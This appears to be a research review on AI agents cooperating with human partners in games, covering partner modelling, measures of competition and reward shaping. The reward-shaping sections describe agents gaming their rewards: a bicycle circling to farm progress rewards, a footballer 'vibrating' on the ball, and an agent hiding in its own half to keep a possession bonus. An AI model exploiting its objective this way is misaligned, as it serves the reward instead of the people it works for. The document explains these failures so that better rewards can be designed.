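Leela is a poor partner because it chooses moves on the assumption that strong play will follow. In an invented example, a sharp move gives the team an 80 per cent chance of winning if the team's next move is the best one, and 30 per cent otherwise. A quiet move gives 70 and 60 per cent. If Leela makes the next move and always finds the best one, the sharp move is better. But in tag team, Maia makes the next move half the time. If Maia finds the best move one time in five, the team finds it 60 per cent of the time. The sharp move then wins 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60 per cent of games, and the quiet move wins 66 per cent.

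Hamade and colleagues built three engines that take the weak partner into account:

- **Tree** searches ahead using only Maia's own suggestions and evaluations.
- **Expector** has models of the other players. In tag team, it considers every possible result of the next two coin flips and picks the move with the best average outcome.
- **Attuned** is Leela after further training on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia.

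Each engine partnered with Maia against a team of Leela and Maia. The scores below are percentages, with a draw counting as half a win, so equal teams would score 50. The last column shows how the same engines did alone against Leela in ordinary chess.

| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5 | 60 | 0.5 |
| Expector | 66.5 | about 56 | 14 |
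| Attuned | 55 | about 56 | 4.5–12.5 |
| Maia itself | 7.5 | 27.5 | 0 |

All three adapted engines beat Leela as partners, although they lost badly to it when playing alone. Being weaker did not help by itself, since a second Maia did very poorly in the same role. In tag team, Expector's own moves reduced its side's winning chances slightly more than Leela's did (1.37 percentage points per move against 1.16). Its Maia partner's smaller losses offset this, at 3.37 points per move compared with 4.21 for the Maia on Leela's team.

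The adapted engines gained partly by learning to set traps for the weak player on the opposing team. In tag team, a version of Expector that only set traps scored 62.5 per cent, and a version that only helped its partner scored 57 per cent. In hand and brain, Tree's choices made its own partner's moves slightly worse on average, and it gained by inducing errors from the opposing team. The helping-only score of 57 per cent is therefore better evidence of good partnership than the headline score of 66.5 per cent.

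The engines also depended on an accurate model of their partner. When Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with a weakened version of Stockfish, another chess program, which was about as strong as Maia but played in a different style, Expector's score fell to 44 per cent. Expector did better when partnered with models of 23 individual players, with a median score of 53.3 per cent, even though it relied on a generic model of players with similar ratings. No people took part, so the experiments did not test whether the engines would help a human partner.

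### Unspoken conventions in Hanabi

In Hanabi, an agent expects its partner to interpret a hint in a particular way. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) compared three collections of two-player games: 425 between people on a public website, 2,040 between a person and one of three programs, and 4,900 simulated games among seven programs. The programs followed hand-written rules and were not trained by reinforcement learning.

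Mean scores were 20.3 for pairs of people, 12.1 for people with programs and 11.7 for pairs of programs when every card on the stacks counted, even after a team lost its last life. Under the published rule, which gives such teams 0, the means were 18.5, 7.2 and 10.7. People playing with programs lost all three lives in 57.4 per cent of games. Programs' scores with each other are therefore a poor guide to their scores with people, and the scoring rule determines whether pairs of programs score higher or lower than people with programs.

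To study communication more directly, Fukushima's team measured how much players got from a hint beyond its literal content:

convention gap = failure rate predicted from literal information − actual failure rate

The literal information is what the hints state and which cards the player can see. In one example, this leaves eight equally likely possibilities for a card, three of which would fit on the stacks. A player with no other information would fail 62.5 per cent of the time. If people in such positions failed only 10 per cent of the time, the gap would be 52.5 percentage points.

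| Who played the card | Partner | Predicted failure (%) | Actual failure (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 31.4 | 5.3 | 26.2 |
| Person | Full | 38.5 | 14.4 | 24.1 |
| Person | Intentional | 37.9 | 17.6 | 20.2 |
| Person | Outer | 40.6 | 34.4 | 6.2 |
| Program | Program | 8.0 | 8.6 | −0.6 |

The program Outer gives hints that add information. Intentional chooses hints to prompt a particular next move from the person, and Full also treats the person's hints as suggestions to play or discard. People took similar risks with all three programs but failed about twice as often with Outer. The original experiment randomly assigned a program to each game, and Fukushima and colleagues also found the difference when they compared the same people's games with different programs.

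People can have wrong expectations too. When people played a card that no hint had pointed to, the failure rate expected from literal information was 68.5 per cent with a human partner, but the actual rate was 22.3 per cent. With a program as partner, the expected rate was 72.2 per cent and the actual rate was 84.3 per cent. People may have read meaning into what the program did not hint at, when there was none.

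The difference between 20.3 and 12.1 is weaker evidence than the contrast between the three programs, because the games between people came from a site whose community publishes its conventions, and two participants supplied 53 per cent of the cards people played in games with programs. A large gap also does not mean that people would understand an agent, since a group of learned agents reached a gap of 21.7 points when playing with copies of themselves.

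Telling an agent the convention is another way to correct its expectation. Chirra and colleagues gave their policy-writing language models a description of conventions human players use. The resulting policies outperformed earlier methods when paired with Will-Hanabi, an existing bot.

### Predicting a partner who is out of sight

Forming the right expectation is harder when the agent often can't see its partner. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies a burrito kitchen in which each player sees only a seven-by-seven square of cells around their own character. Both players receive the same reward for each delivery. During training, the agent also receives small rewards for useful steps such as chopping, and these rewards fade towards zero.

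Their agent, PIP, differs from earlier agents in two ways. It trains with artificial partners from a generator that learned from both players' views, which helps the generator distinguish kinds of behaviour that look alike from one view. PIP also keeps a running estimate of where its partner is and what the partner is likely to do next. During training, the partner's true positions and actions are used to correct these estimates, but in play the agent has only its own view.

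Yang's team compared PIP with GAMMA and GOAT, two earlier methods that also train agents with generated partners. GAMMA samples these partners at random, and GOAT searches for ones the agent plays badly with. Sixty-six people played a two-minute game with each agent, in random order and without knowing which was which.

| Agent | Mean reward | People who ranked it first |
|---|---|---|
| PIP | 476.0 | 48 (72.7%) |
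| GOAT | 370.4 | 8 (12.1%) |
| GAMMA | 355.7 | 10 (15.2%) |

In tests with 12 unfamiliar programs in the most open kitchen, GAMMA scored 163. Adding only the new partner generator raised this to 182, adding only the estimates raised it to 183, and adding both raised it to 249. The estimates helped most with the partners that were out of sight most often. These results are good evidence that better expectations about a partner can improve play without a new delivery reward, though two minutes is too short to show how people and agents would adapt to each other.

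### Telling the two faults apart

To find out which fault an agent has, a developer can keep the reward fixed and retrain the agent with partners who behave more like its intended users. If people then do better with the agent, its old expectations of its partners were at least part of the problem. The developer can then keep the realistic partners and change only the reward. If people improve again, that suggests the original objective was wrong.

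For example, in the earlier two-target game, the slower agent has time for either A (10 points) or B (4 points), and the faster agent has time for both. The real partner again catches A 80 per cent of the time if the agent leaves it. Suppose both agents first train with clumsy partners who catch A only 30 per cent of the time.

| Training | Slower agent | Real partner's expected points | Faster agent | Real partner's expected points |
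|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy partners, shared reward | Takes A | 0 | Takes both | 0 |
| Realistic partners, shared reward | Leaves A | 8 | Takes both | 0 |
| Realistic partners, partner's points count 1.5 times | Leaves A | 8 | Leaves A | 8 |

Better training partners were enough to correct the slower agent's wrong expectation, but they made no difference to the faster agent. If the partner wants to make catches, the faster agent has the wrong objective and needs a different reward.

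The order of the tests matters because a large enough change to the reward can hide a wrong expectation about the partner. Suppose the slower agent still trains with clumsy partners, but their points are multiplied by 2.5 in its reward. Leaving A is then worth 4 + 2.5 × 3 = 11.5, which is more than the 10 for taking it, so the agent leaves A to the real partner and the problem appears to be fixed. But the agent would also leave A to a person who does miss it 70 per cent of the time, and that team would score an average of 7 points instead of 10.

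The *Overcooked* and burrito-kitchen experiments kept rewarding agents for the team's deliveries but changed how they learned about their partners. The agents improved, which suggests that their earlier problem was wrong expectations about their partners. The *Honor of Kings* agent's problem seems to have been more with its reward, since its behaviour improved after Gao and colleagues changed that reward.

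Reward design can correct an agent's objective, but correcting its expectations about how a person will play requires different training partners, more varied situations or better information about that person. For example, doubling the points for every soup would not teach an agent that people use both pots. Even the effect of a bonus for creating openings for a teammate depends on the training partners, because the agent learns which openings are useful from how those partners use them.

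## How competition with a partner is detected and measured

A developer who changes an agent's reward or its training partners needs to check whether people now do better with it. The team's score alone can't show this, because in the two-target game it was highest when the fast agent took both targets and left its partner with none. So researchers also search the record of play for signs of competition and ask people what the agent was like to play with.

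### Signs in the record of play

| Sign | One way to count it |
|---|---|
| The agent takes targets that its partner was after | Targets the partner chose first but the agent took, divided by all targets the partner chose |
| The scores are unequal | The agent's score minus the partner's score |
| The partner is idle | Share of the playing time in which the partner does nothing useful |
| The agent blocks the partner's path | Number of the partner's moves that fail because the agent is in the way |
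| The partner does worse than with another agent | The partner's average score with this agent minus the average with the other |

Only the last of these five measures compares the partner's results with a baseline, which is needed to show that an agent is a competitor. If the partner cares about their own points, this measure is the human gain. The other four suggest how the partner's loss happens, and each can be misleading.

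In the apple corridor, for instance, the agent picks up the near apple on the first step, before the partner has shown any interest in it. A count of stolen targets would be zero, even though the partner has lost the only apple within reach. Unequal scores may mean only that the agent is collecting things its partner could never get. The agent can also even up the scores by collecting less, but this doesn't help the partner if nobody collects what the agent leaves. A partner who stands still may be waiting for soup to cook, so inactivity isn't necessarily a sign of competition.

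Suppose many people each play one round with agent X and one with agent Y, and both rounds have the same supply of targets. The following averages are invented.

| | With agent X | With agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Targets the person chose | 40 | 40 |
| Chosen targets that the agent took | 12 | 2 |
| Person's score | 90 | 120 |
| Agent's score | 210 | 150 |
| Team's score | 300 | 270 |

Agent X took 30 per cent of the targets people had chosen, and agent Y took 5 per cent. People scored 30 points less with X than with Y, and they finished 120 points behind X but 30 points behind Y. The team still scored more with X, so a developer who looked only at the team's score would pick it.

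### Five agents in a target-catching game

Mayer and colleagues measured most of these signs in their target-catching experiment and also recorded which agent people preferred. They analysed data from 287 adults in the United States. Each person played four three-minute rounds, one with each of two agents in each half of the experiment. At most 5 targets could be on the screen in one half, and at most 15 in the other. The agents changed colour between halves, so people had no reason to think they were playing with the same agents again.

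Players clicked on a target, and their character headed for the point where it could catch that target. A marker then showed which target each player was pursuing. The record therefore includes people's intentions, which researchers would have to guess in most games. The players' skill did not affect the supply of targets. When somebody caught a target, the program kept calculating its path and released a new one only when the caught one would have left the arena. A fast agent could not make more targets appear, so each target it caught was one fewer for the person.

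All five agents were planners, and none of them learned by reinforcement learning. The basic program searched through sequences of up to three targets and followed the one worth the most points. The agents differed in how they took account of the person:

- **Ignorant** considered every target, including the one the person was pursuing.
- **Omit** left out the person's target and any others the person would catch on the way to it.
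- **Divide** also left out targets it could not catch in the half of the arena away from the person.
- **Delay** was Omit with a pause before each new choice, matched to the person's own recent response times.
- **Bottom-Feeder** was Omit with the values reversed, so it went for the least valuable targets.

After each pair of rounds, people chose the agent they preferred. The table gives the percentage of pairings in which they chose each one.

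| Agent | At most 5 targets | At most 15 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-Feeder | 67% | 44% |
| Omit | 65% | 62% |
| Delay | 50% | 54% |
| Divide | 49% | 68% |
| Ignorant | 20% | 23% |

Ignorant scored more for itself than any other agent did, and people scored least when they played with it. When there were few targets, its teams also had the highest combined score, though Omit's teams came close. When there were many, the two agents' teams scored about the same. Only about 29 people compared any given pair of agents, so each comparison is imprecise, but Ignorant lost all eight, and at most 29 per cent of people preferred it in any of them.

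Leaving targets to the person was not enough to make an agent popular. People liked the Bottom-Feeder agent best when targets were scarce, because it left the valuable ones alone. When targets were plentiful, people could see it wasting time on ones worth very little, and they rated it the least competent agent.

### What predicted people's choices

To find out which signs mattered to people, Mayer's team fitted a model in which the choice between agents X and Y depends on the differences between them:

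log(probability of choosing X ÷ probability of choosing Y) = β₀ + β₁(X₁ − Y₁) + β₂(X₂ − Y₂) + …

Here X₁ and Y₁ are the two agents' values on the first measure, such as the number of steals, and β₁ is the weight of that measure. A negative weight means people tended to avoid agents with high values. The Bayes factor shows how strongly the data support including the measure in the model. A Bayes factor above 3 counts as moderate evidence, and one above 10 as strong.

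| Measure | Weight, few targets | Bayes factor | Weight, many targets | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steals by the agent | −0.75 | 8,102 | −0.20 | 2.5 |
| Score inequality | −0.30 | 7.1 | −0.47 | 272 |
| Person's score | 0.26 | 1.2 | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| Agent's score | 0.33 | 1.4 | 0.06 | 0.8 |
| Path crossings | −0.05 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.6 |

People avoided agents that finished with a very different score from their own, whether targets were scarce or plentiful. Steals clearly put them off only when targets were scarce. If two agents were otherwise equal, one extra unit of steals on the model's scale would reduce the share of people choosing the agent that stole more from 50 to about 32 per cent.

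There was no good evidence that people chose the agent they scored most with. With few targets, they scored most with Delay but chose it only half the time. The model can't fully separate the effect of score inequality from the effects of the two scores, because inequality is the absolute difference between them. When the agent is ahead, inequality equals the agent's score minus the person's, so people who dislike the gap would make much the same choices as people who dislike scoring little beside a high-scoring agent. People also seemed to mind the gap less when they were ahead.

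The five measures together predicted 62 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. People's questionnaire ratings predicted 84 per cent with few targets and 81 per cent with many. Part of that advantage is unsurprising, since people gave the ratings just before they chose. With few targets, the most influential ratings were of whether the person and the agent were a team and whether they had a similar playing style. Competence ratings had little influence. People rated the Ignorant agent as competent as the Divide and Delay agents when there were few targets, but when they chose between Ignorant and either of those agents, about three-quarters chose the other agent.

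Players were told to aim for a high team score. When targets were scarce, teams with Ignorant scored highest, but people preferred a different agent, which suggests that they wanted something besides a high score. One participant wrote that the preferred agent "felt less like competition and more like a fellow teammate". Nobody played alone or with an agent that stood still, so the experiment compares the agents only with each other and does not show whether people would have caught more targets without Ignorant.

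### Hanabi players and the team score

Hanabi players take turns and share a single team score, so there are no individual scores to compare and no targets to steal. Researchers have to rely more on what people report. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared SmartBot, an agent that follows hand-written rules, with Other-Play, an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Other-Play's training method was meant to prevent private conventions that a new partner would not understand.

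Twenty-nine people each played three games with SmartBot and three with Other-Play, without knowing which agent was which. The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but people favoured SmartBot on all seven questions comparing the agents. They preferred it, trusted it more, understood it better and thought it the better player. The 19 more experienced players rated Other-Play lower than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about equally.

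The eighth question, about mental workload, had no clear winner. The comments suggest this was because some people found Other-Play less work once they had given up trying to cooperate with it. After it failed to act on several hints, one participant said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". A low workload rating can therefore be a sign that the human partner has stopped trying to cooperate.

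Some people disliked the agent they scored more points with. Three players scored 24 out of 25 in a game with the Other-Play agent, but all three gave SmartBot the strongest preference rating on the scale.

| Player | Total over three games with Other-Play | Total over three games with SmartBot |
|---|---|---|
| Participant 6 | 57 | 28 |
| Participant 19 | 68 | 48 |
| Participant 20 | 70 | 35 |

The last of these players averaged nearly 12 points more per game with the agent they liked less. Chance probably exaggerates the differences, because Siu and colleagues singled out these players for their high scores with Other-Play, and each total depends on only three deals of the cards. But the scores don't easily explain the three players' preferences.

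In a larger experiment, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people play Hanabi with a range of agents and looked for measures that predict how people rate an agent's teamwork. The score that a person and an agent achieved together had a correlation of 0.35 with the rating. The correlation fell to 0.20 without RandomBot, an agent that nobody would expect to play well. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in ratings that the score accounts for, about 12 per cent with RandomBot and about 4 per cent without it.

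Other measures predicted people's preferences better, and researchers can calculate them without human players. They include how varied an agent's actions are, whether it makes moves that are worse than an available alternative whatever the cards turn out to be, and how well it plays with other programs. People could also press a button during the game to mark a questionable move, so researchers could link each complaint to a particular action.

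The agents people rated highest in this experiment included some trained by off-belief learning, a form of reinforcement learning that discourages an agent from reading hidden meanings into its partner's moves. So people's dislike of Other-Play in the 2021 experiment was not a dislike of reinforcement learning in general. It isn't evidence of competition either, because Other-Play took nothing from its partners. A poor rating shows that something is wrong with an agent but doesn't identify the fault. Other-Play's fault was that its hints and moves were hard to understand, which self-play can cause even when the reward is right.

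### Standard questionnaires for cooperation

Ratings are hard to compare when every experiment uses its own questions. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents two standard questionnaires with answers from 1 to 6. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about how the partner behaved in one session, such as whether it made its goals clear. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements, three each about the team as a whole, the partner's contribution and the person's own contribution.

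The validation involved 409 people in three settings: Hanabi, a fact-checking chatbot and a route planner for electric cars. In the Hanabi study, 94 students each played two games with another person, two with a program whose rules came from human play, and two with a reinforcement-learning agent. The table gives their average ratings.

| Rating | Human partner | Rule-based program | Reinforcement-learning agent |
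|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Team as a whole | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Person's own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

On both scales, participants rated the partners in the order that Attig and colleagues had predicted. The learned agent scored far below the other two partners, while the difference between the human and the rule-based program was small and, on the overall teaming score, not statistically significant. After playing but before filling in the questionnaires, participants learned whether their partner had been human. This may have raised the ratings of human partners, but it can't explain the difference between the two programs. However, the learned agent had trained only with the rule-based program, so its low ratings are weak evidence about agents with better training.

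The three statements about the person's own contribution worked poorly. They should show when the person was left with nothing to do, but the average barely changed from one partner to another. The answers were also inconsistent with each other in the Hanabi study, where Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency, was between 0.37 and 0.50. The lowest acceptable value is usually 0.7. Attig's team suggests that people tend to see themselves as cooperative whoever they play with, and that Hanabi gives them little choice about contributing. Answers were more consistent in the chatbot study, where people could decide how much to do themselves. For now, the record of play is a safer guide to whether the person was idle.

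A high rating on these scales does not show that an agent improved anyone's results. Perceived cooperativity correlated strongly with perceived competence (0.74 on average), and people can see an agent as competent even while it takes their targets. Attig and colleagues recommend that future studies compare the ratings with objective measures such as task performance and error rates.

### Agents trained to win that people liked

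People do not always dislike having a teammate that was trained to win. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game *Quake III Arena*. Each team tries to carry the other team's flag back to its own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins.

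The agents were trained to maximise their team's probability of winning. One result per match is too little information to learn from, so each agent also had an internal reward for 13 kinds of game event, such as picking up a flag. Thirty agents trained together. From time to time, those that won too rarely copied the policy and internal rewards of stronger ones, sometimes with random changes, so the internal rewards gradually shifted towards whatever won matches. Training did not reward agents for being pleasant to play with.

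*Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) describes a tournament in which forty people with experience of first-person games played in random teams of people and agents. They did not know which players were agents, and they could not talk to each other. In a survey, they rated the trained agents as more collaborative than the human participants. People were also more likely to win with an agent on their side, so for a player who wanted to win, the agents were more helpful than human teammates. The only people who beat a team of two agents had an agent as their teammate, and even they had only a 5 per cent chance of winning.

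This is evidence against the idea that people resent agents trained to win, but it is weak because the 2019 account includes no figures for the ratings, and people may have called a teammate collaborative because they won with it.

Several features of the game and the training could explain the difference from the target-catching game. A capture counts for the whole team and is possible only while the team's own flag is at its base, so a player who stays to defend helps a teammate capture. The agents had also trained with many different teammates. Midway through training they often followed a teammate, but they mostly stopped as they learned to divide the work. The experiment did not vary these features separately, so it can't show which mattered.

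Unequal contributions did not necessarily spoil the game for people either. In a later test, Jaderberg and colleagues gave agents a reaction delay similar to a human's, and the agents still captured, picked up and recovered more flags than people. If the agents in the survey did the same, counting contributions would have classed them as competitors even though their teammates praised them.

In an *Overcooked* experiment, people also had their highest average score with the agent they liked best. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) introduced this agent, which had trained with many self-play partners, including earlier and less skilled versions of them. People's preferences also showed a difference that the scores did not. They made similar numbers of deliveries with two of the other agents, but significantly preferred the one that had trained with a model of human play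 (p = 0.003).

### Liking an agent and being helped by it

Much of this evidence concerns which agent people liked, but people don't always prefer the agent that helps them most. Some Hanabi players scored far more with the agent they rejected. In the target-catching game with few targets, Bottom-Feeder was the most popular agent, although neither the person's score nor the team's was highest with it. *Who is Helping Whom?* similarly treats opinions from user studies as limited evidence about the quality of cooperation, so it measures mutual reliance.

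How much this matters depends on what the person wants from the game.

| The person's goal | Evidence that the agent helps |
|---|---|
| Their own points | The person's score, compared with the same person's score with a baseline agent |
| The team's points | The team's score, compared with the same baseline |
| Practice at a skill | Chances to use the skill, and the person's results in a later game without the agent |
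| An enjoyable game | The person's choice of agent, and ratings given without knowing which agent it was |

The best measure of an agent depends on whether people want points or want to enjoy the game. Their opinion of the agent can't replace a comparison of scores if they want points, but if they want enjoyment, their preference is direct evidence that the agent gave them what they wanted and is a better measure than a high score. Researchers should therefore ask about goals before the game, because people who have just lost may describe their goals differently.

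When targets were scarce, people scored lower with Ignorant than with the other four agents. That makes Ignorant a competitor, relative to those agents, for anyone who wanted points of their own, whether or not it was popular. It seems to have lowered people's scores by stealing targets. The team scored higher with Ignorant, but people's choices show that most of them didn't think this made up for their own lower scores.

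Counting steals and blocked moves can't show whether an agent helps its partner. An agent that never moves steals nothing and, in an open arena, rarely blocks anyone. Comparing the human's score with this agent to their score with an idle agent would give a human gain of zero, correctly classing the agent as neither a competitor nor a helper.

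## Adding bonuses for helpful acts

If an agent keeps taking targets that its human partner was about to catch, the most direct remedy is to reward it for leaving them. Researchers call this *reward shaping*. They add a bonus F to the game's own reward r and train the agent on the sum:

training reward = r + F

Designers mostly add bonuses to speed up learning in games where points are rare. One well-known kind of bonus provably doesn't change which policy is best. That makes it safe, but it also means the bonus can't turn a competitor into a helper if competing brings the highest score. Other bonuses can, but the agent may find a way to collect them without helping anybody.

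### A bicycle that went in circles

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with an example small enough to work out by hand. The agent rides along a row of four positions, losing 1 point per move, and gets 100 points for the final move to the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, a move forward along the row earns 2 points and a move back costs 1, so each trip forward and back earns 1 point. With no time limit, the agent can earn more by riding back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

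Taking away 3 points for every move back fixes this. The agent then loses 2 points on a trip forward and back, as it did before the bonus was added.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this cure into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s) (phi), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, its bonus is

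F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. On the bicycle track, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses the gain when it goes back. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that lack this form.

To see why the best policy stays the same, add up the bonuses over a short game that starts in s₀, passes through s₁ and s₂, and ends in s₃:

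[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The extra terms in a longer game cancel in the same way. If the designer gives the end of the game a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence this term, because it depends only on where the game began. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the policy that was best without the bonus is still best with it.

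The same holds from any point in the game. Shaping changes the value of each action to Q(s, a) − Φ(s) and the value of the state to V(s) − Φ(s), so the difference between them, the advantage, stays the same.

In Case 1 of the two-target game, the agent could take target A for 10 points, or take B for 4 and leave A to its partner. A designer who wants it to leave A might add an ordinary bonus of 7 for doing so, or might give a potential of 7 to the state in which the agent has left A. With γ = 1, an agent with an individual reward would then receive:

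| Agent's choice | Game points | With an ordinary bonus | With a potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take B, leave A | 4 | 4 + 7 = 11 | 4 + 7 − 7 = 4 |

The agent loses the potential-based bonus when the game ends, so it still takes A. A larger potential would make no difference, because the agent would lose the larger bonus too.

Such a bonus can still help an agent find a good policy sooner. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that it has the same effect on certain learning methods as starting them with different estimates of how good each state is. The bonus serves as a hint about where to look first, and a perfect hint would set each state's potential to its value under the best policy. As Klassen notes, every state would then have a shaped value of zero, which would make learning easy because the agent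 could find the best action by comparing immediate rewards.

*An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* tested these hints as a way to encourage teamwork in KeepAway, a simulated football exercise in which one team tries to keep the ball from another. The bonuses encouraged players to stay a minimum distance from their teammates or to take on particular roles. These acts can help a team keep the ball, so the bonus and the game's own reward encourage the same behaviour, which they don't in Case 1 with an individual reward.

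### What changes when several agents learn

When several players are learning, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. The usual solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no player can get a higher return by changing only their own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based bonuses leave these equilibria unchanged, however many players receive them. If the other players' policies are fixed, the bonuses change every return a player could get by the same amount, so that player's best policy stays the same. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) also proved that the equilibria are unchanged, in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*.

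A game can have several equilibria, and a bonus can affect which one the players reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with a small game for two learning agents. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which gives 9 points, and a risky one. In the risky branch, each agent picks one of two actions. They get 10 points if the actions match and lose 10 if they differ. Matching and playing safe are both equilibria, but failing to match is not, since the first agent would score more by choosing the safe branch.

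Without a bonus, the agents learned to match 72 per cent of the time. When the designers gave the matching state a high potential, the figure rose to 100 per cent. When they gave it to the mismatched state instead, the figure fell to zero. The agents settled on the safe branch, which was an equilibrium of the original game, rather than learning to mismatch.

Another set of agents received ordinary bonuses of 10 for entering the risky branch and 30 for mismatching. A mismatch was then worth 10 + 30 − 10 = 30 points, compared with 20 for a match and 9 for playing safe, and the agents learned to mismatch.

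A potential-based bonus might therefore make an agent more helpful if the game already has an equilibrium in which the agent helps and the agent would otherwise settle on a worse one. Case 1 with an individual reward has no such equilibrium, because the partner can only go for A and the agent always scores more by getting there first. The experiment also paired two learning programs, which could adjust to each other over thousands of games. A human partner has existing habits and may not follow the agent to the better equilibrium.

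### Bonuses that can make helping pay

An ordinary bonus can change the agent's choice in Case 1. Without a bonus, leaving A is worth 4 points to the agent, so any bonus above 6 makes the agent leave it, and the team scores 14 instead of 10. The hard part is defining "leaving A" so that the agent can't collect the bonus in some other way.

If the game gives the bonus of 7 every time the agent turns away from A, the agent can collect 35 points in a ten-step round without catching anything, by alternating one step towards A with one step away. It would get only 11 by leaving A and fetching B. The bonuses also stop when the partner catches A, so a bonus meant to stop the agent competing for A would reward it for standing in the partner's way.

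Slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar failure in robot football. The designer rewards a player for getting the ball, as a step towards scoring. The player then "vibrates", touching the ball repeatedly without trying to score, because the rewards for touching it add up to more than the reward for a goal.

The designer could instead give the bonus once per target, and only when the partner catches it. This stops the repeated collection, but the agent's choice now depends on how reliable the partner is. If the partner catches A with probability p, leaving it is worth 4 + 7p to the agent, which is more than 10 only when p is above about 0.86. An agent with a less reliable partner would go back to taking A, even though that partner may need the practice most. The size of bonus needed also depends on the agent's own ability. The faster agent in Case 2 can score 14 points by taking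 both targets, so with a partner who catches A 80 per cent of the time, the bonus would have to exceed 12.5.

Even a well-defined act may help one person and hinder another. *Overcooked* agents often receive a small bonus during training for putting an onion in a pot. Adding onions helps a partner who is making onion soup, but *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* describes a partner who wanted to make tomato soup and an agent that had learned to cook only onions. The agent added onions to the tomatoes, and the mixed soup was worthless. A bonus for adding onions would have rewarded the agent for spoiling the soup.

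### Possession bonuses in a team sport

Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues (2019) at the games company Electronic Arts tried several bonuses one after another, so readers can see how each affected a teammate. Their paper, *On Multi-Agent Learning in Team Sports Games*, used a simplified simulator of a team sport in which players move, pass and shoot. All the agents received +1 when their side scored and −1 when it conceded.

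In one-on-one games against a scripted opponent, an agent trained on goals alone scored 22 per cent of the goals. Zhao and colleagues then added a reward of 0.8 for gaining the ball and a penalty of 0.8 for losing it, and the agent scored 80 per cent. With a different learning method, the same bonus produced an agent that won the ball and wandered around its own half until time ran out. The scripted opponent was programmed not to chase it there, so the agent could keep the 0.8 it had collected for winning the ball without risking the penalty for losing it.

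They then gave the agent a teammate. The teammate and both opponents followed scripts, so any change in how much the teammate took part came from the agent's behaviour. The table shows each player's share of goals and possession time.

| Bonus added to the goal reward | Agent's goals | Teammate's goals | Opponents' goals | Agent's possession | Teammate's possession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.8 when the agent gains or loses the ball | 54% | 20% | 26% | 30% | 18% |
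| The same, and −0.8 when the teammate loses the ball | 20% | 46% | 34% | 36% | 22% |

An earlier version than these two gave the agent +0.8 whenever anyone on its team gained the ball and −0.8 whenever anyone lost it. The agent learned nothing useful in attack or defence, and the team lost overall. Credit assignment is a likely reason, since the agent's reward also changed with its teammate's actions.

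With the individual bonus, the agent chased opponents, won the ball and shot. Its team was winning, but its scripted teammate had the ball less than either opponent. *Winning Isn't Everything* (Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues, 2019) presents the same result as a way to assist a low-skill player, with the teammate standing in for the person. That is reasonable if the person wants to win, but someone who wanted to score might be disappointed.

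The penalty for the teammate's losses was meant to make the agent help the teammate score and keep the ball. The teammate's share of the goals rose from 20 to 46 per cent, and its share of possession rose from 18 to 22 per cent. The agent spent more time defending its own goal, and when it won the ball it passed to the teammate to score. But the team's share of the goals fell from 74 to 66 per cent.

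When the agent wins the ball and loses it again, the +0.8 and −0.8 cancel, much as they would with a potential-based bonus. The penalty for the teammate losing the ball has no matching bonus, so the agent ends up 0.8 worse off when the teammate wins the ball and loses it. This changes the objective. The agent can now avoid the penalty by helping the teammate keep the ball or by making sure the teammate never gets it. In this experiment the agent passed, perhaps because it also earned a point for the teammate's goals. With a clumsier teammate, the agent might have done better to keep the ball.

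The results depended on the teammate as well as the bonus. Zhao and colleagues trained a second agent with the same individual bonus but paired it with the high-scoring agent from the first row of the table. The new agent became a defender, scoring 26 per cent of the goals while its partner scored 50 per cent. With a weak teammate, the same bonus had produced an attacker. A developer who wants an agent to support weaker players therefore can't rely on a possession bonus that worked with a strong partner.

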